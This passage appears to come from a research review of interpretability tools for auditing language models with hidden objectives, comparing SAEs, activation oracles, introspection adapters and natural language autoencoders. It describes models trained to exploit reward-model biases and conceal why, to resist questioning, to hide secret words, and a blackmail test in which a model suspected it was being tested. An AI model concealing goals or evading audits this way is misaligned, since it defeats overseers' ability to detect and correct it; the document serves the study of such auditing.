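Tools also distracted the investigator. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. The number of runs in which it identified the behaviour rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for a model that gives animal welfare strong weight. Honesty steering often made models falsely report faults, and the investigator followed up these reports.

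The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. This underuse is why the helper mattered so much, and it suggests that the ranking could change with a more capable investigator. A person or a stronger model might have understood the programming latent. The experiment therefore measures how useful SAE output is to one fairly small model, and an expert could get more from it.

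### Why there was no linear probe

None of the 13 tool sets included a linear probe. To train one for the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the investigator would need conversations with Anthropic staff and with other people, and would only think to collect those after guessing the hidden behaviour.

An auditor could use a ready-made deception probe instead. But all 56 models are hiding something, so a high score would add little unless scores rose on particular subjects, showing the investigator where to look. AuditBench did not test this. Its honesty vector came from a pair of honest and dishonest replies, much like the contrasts used to train some probes. But the tool added the vector to the activations rather than using it to score them, so its poor results are weak evidence about how a probe would do.

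### A hidden objective and the right training data

Further evidence on SAEs comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective is to please the reward models that score its replies during training. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to conceal why. Most of the human teams in the audit mentioned earlier found this model's objective.

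In 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reported that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success.

This result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, because it depended on the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may have been mainly an indirect way to search for those documents, which an auditor with the training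 data can find directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a new version of the audit with a more recent agent and an SAE trained only on general text. This SAE did not reliably improve the success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. It had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no latent for the idea that connects them. An auditor could have listed many of these biases without learning that the model was exploiting known faults in reward models.

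Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with a general SAE in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden objective and trained it to resist questioning. After this training, two black-box techniques that had worked on the original model, including user sampling, almost never revealed anything. The researchers added up each latent's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts from one of their training sets, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

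One of these latents fired on the invented documents and where the model acted on its biases, such as by quoting a country's population for no reason, recommending films or urging users to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same latent fired mostly on chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual description would have been little help to an auditor. The researchers knew what they were looking for and had prompts that brought out the biases. They did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

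### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle replaces the list of latents with a conversation. It is a copy of the language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. An auditor can feed it activations from the suspect model and ask, for instance, what secret the model is keeping. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation v at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, after its second layer:

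new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The formula scales v to the length of h so that activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The researchers used about a million examples to train the oracles to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the place an activation came from. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on one H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. At an assumed $4 an hour, training the larger oracle would cost $360 in computing, plus staff time.

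Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that give hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a coded instruction and conceal it, the rates were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

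In these tests, the researchers trained the oracles on the original models and used fine-tuned copies of those models as the suspects. An auditor may not have a clean earlier version of the suspect model to train an oracle on.

The oracles also give wrong answers confidently. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that 49.4% of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. Other answers were specific but invented. For example, when a model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in the word "BANANA".

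Even a correct answer can mislead, because an oracle trained to predict nearby words may reconstruct the text and answer from that. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles with and without a key piece of information, then applied the oracle to stretches of reasoning with identical wording. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

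The oracle's AUROC for detecting replies swayed by the user's opinion was 0.55 to 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so the true gap is probably smaller. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) disputes this part of the criticism. It found that the oracles tend to answer "no" to every question, which hides a useful signal in how strongly they lean towards "yes". On a similar task, an oracle that was right 50% of the time had an AUROC of 0.83. The tendency to answer "no" may not explain the earlier result, which was already an AUROC.

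Bauer and colleagues improved the training, mainly with better questions and answers, and made the oracles less vague. The new oracles still frequently give made-up answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

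### Teaching a model to report its own habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies state its behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the same weights to a new version of the model and ask it what is unusual about itself.

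The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box method. Those rates come from the models before the correction. Text completion with a helper reached 58.0% on the corrected models, so it is unclear whether this tool still leads.

The method revealed 16 of the 52 biases in the open replication of the hidden-objective model, whereas the unmodified model's replies revealed two. But the replies never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of odd habits without the explanation, as with the SAE. The method also produced reports of some form of sandbagging in 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models that don't sandbag, so the auditor would have to check each report against the model's behaviour.

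### Descriptions instead of latents

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, keep the main advantage of SAEs, since an auditor doesn't need a label or a question to use them. The copy of the model that describes an activation is called the verbalizer, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description is the reconstructor. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises

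loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The share of variance explained rose from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

In their audit of the model with the hidden objective, agents with this tool found the objective even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read in descriptions of the model's activations that this was a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's training text had not included the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so it already contained some information about them.

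The researchers also read the layer where earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias, an advantage an ordinary auditor would lack. When they trained autoencoders at a later layer, the descriptions included specific biases but not the idea behind them. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. When agents could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, which included the invented ones, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

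The descriptions contained many false statements about the text the model was processing, and further training did not make them more accurate. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general subject rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens. For example, one description correctly placed a text among Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. An auditor can check claims like these against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check.

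*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the training goal allows this, because a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence from a closely related system. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

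Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer, but a verbalizer can mention Russian without any such hint. Anthropic's auditors followed up a lead of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and traced unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors now commonly use these tools on models before release.

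Natural language autoencoders are expensive to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, about $2,300 at the price assumed above. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. A verbalizer trained for the original model may be good enough. On 12 copies trained to conceal a secret word, such verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of tokens, often enough for an auditor to notice the repetition.

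A verbalizer takes far more computation than an SAE because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, each activation takes 500 × 18 billion = 9 trillion operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as a full SAE encoder and more than a billion times as many as a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run a verbalizer on every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

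Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and they can miss the important ones. In a test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each reply, which was thousands of tokens long. The model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the replies themselves.
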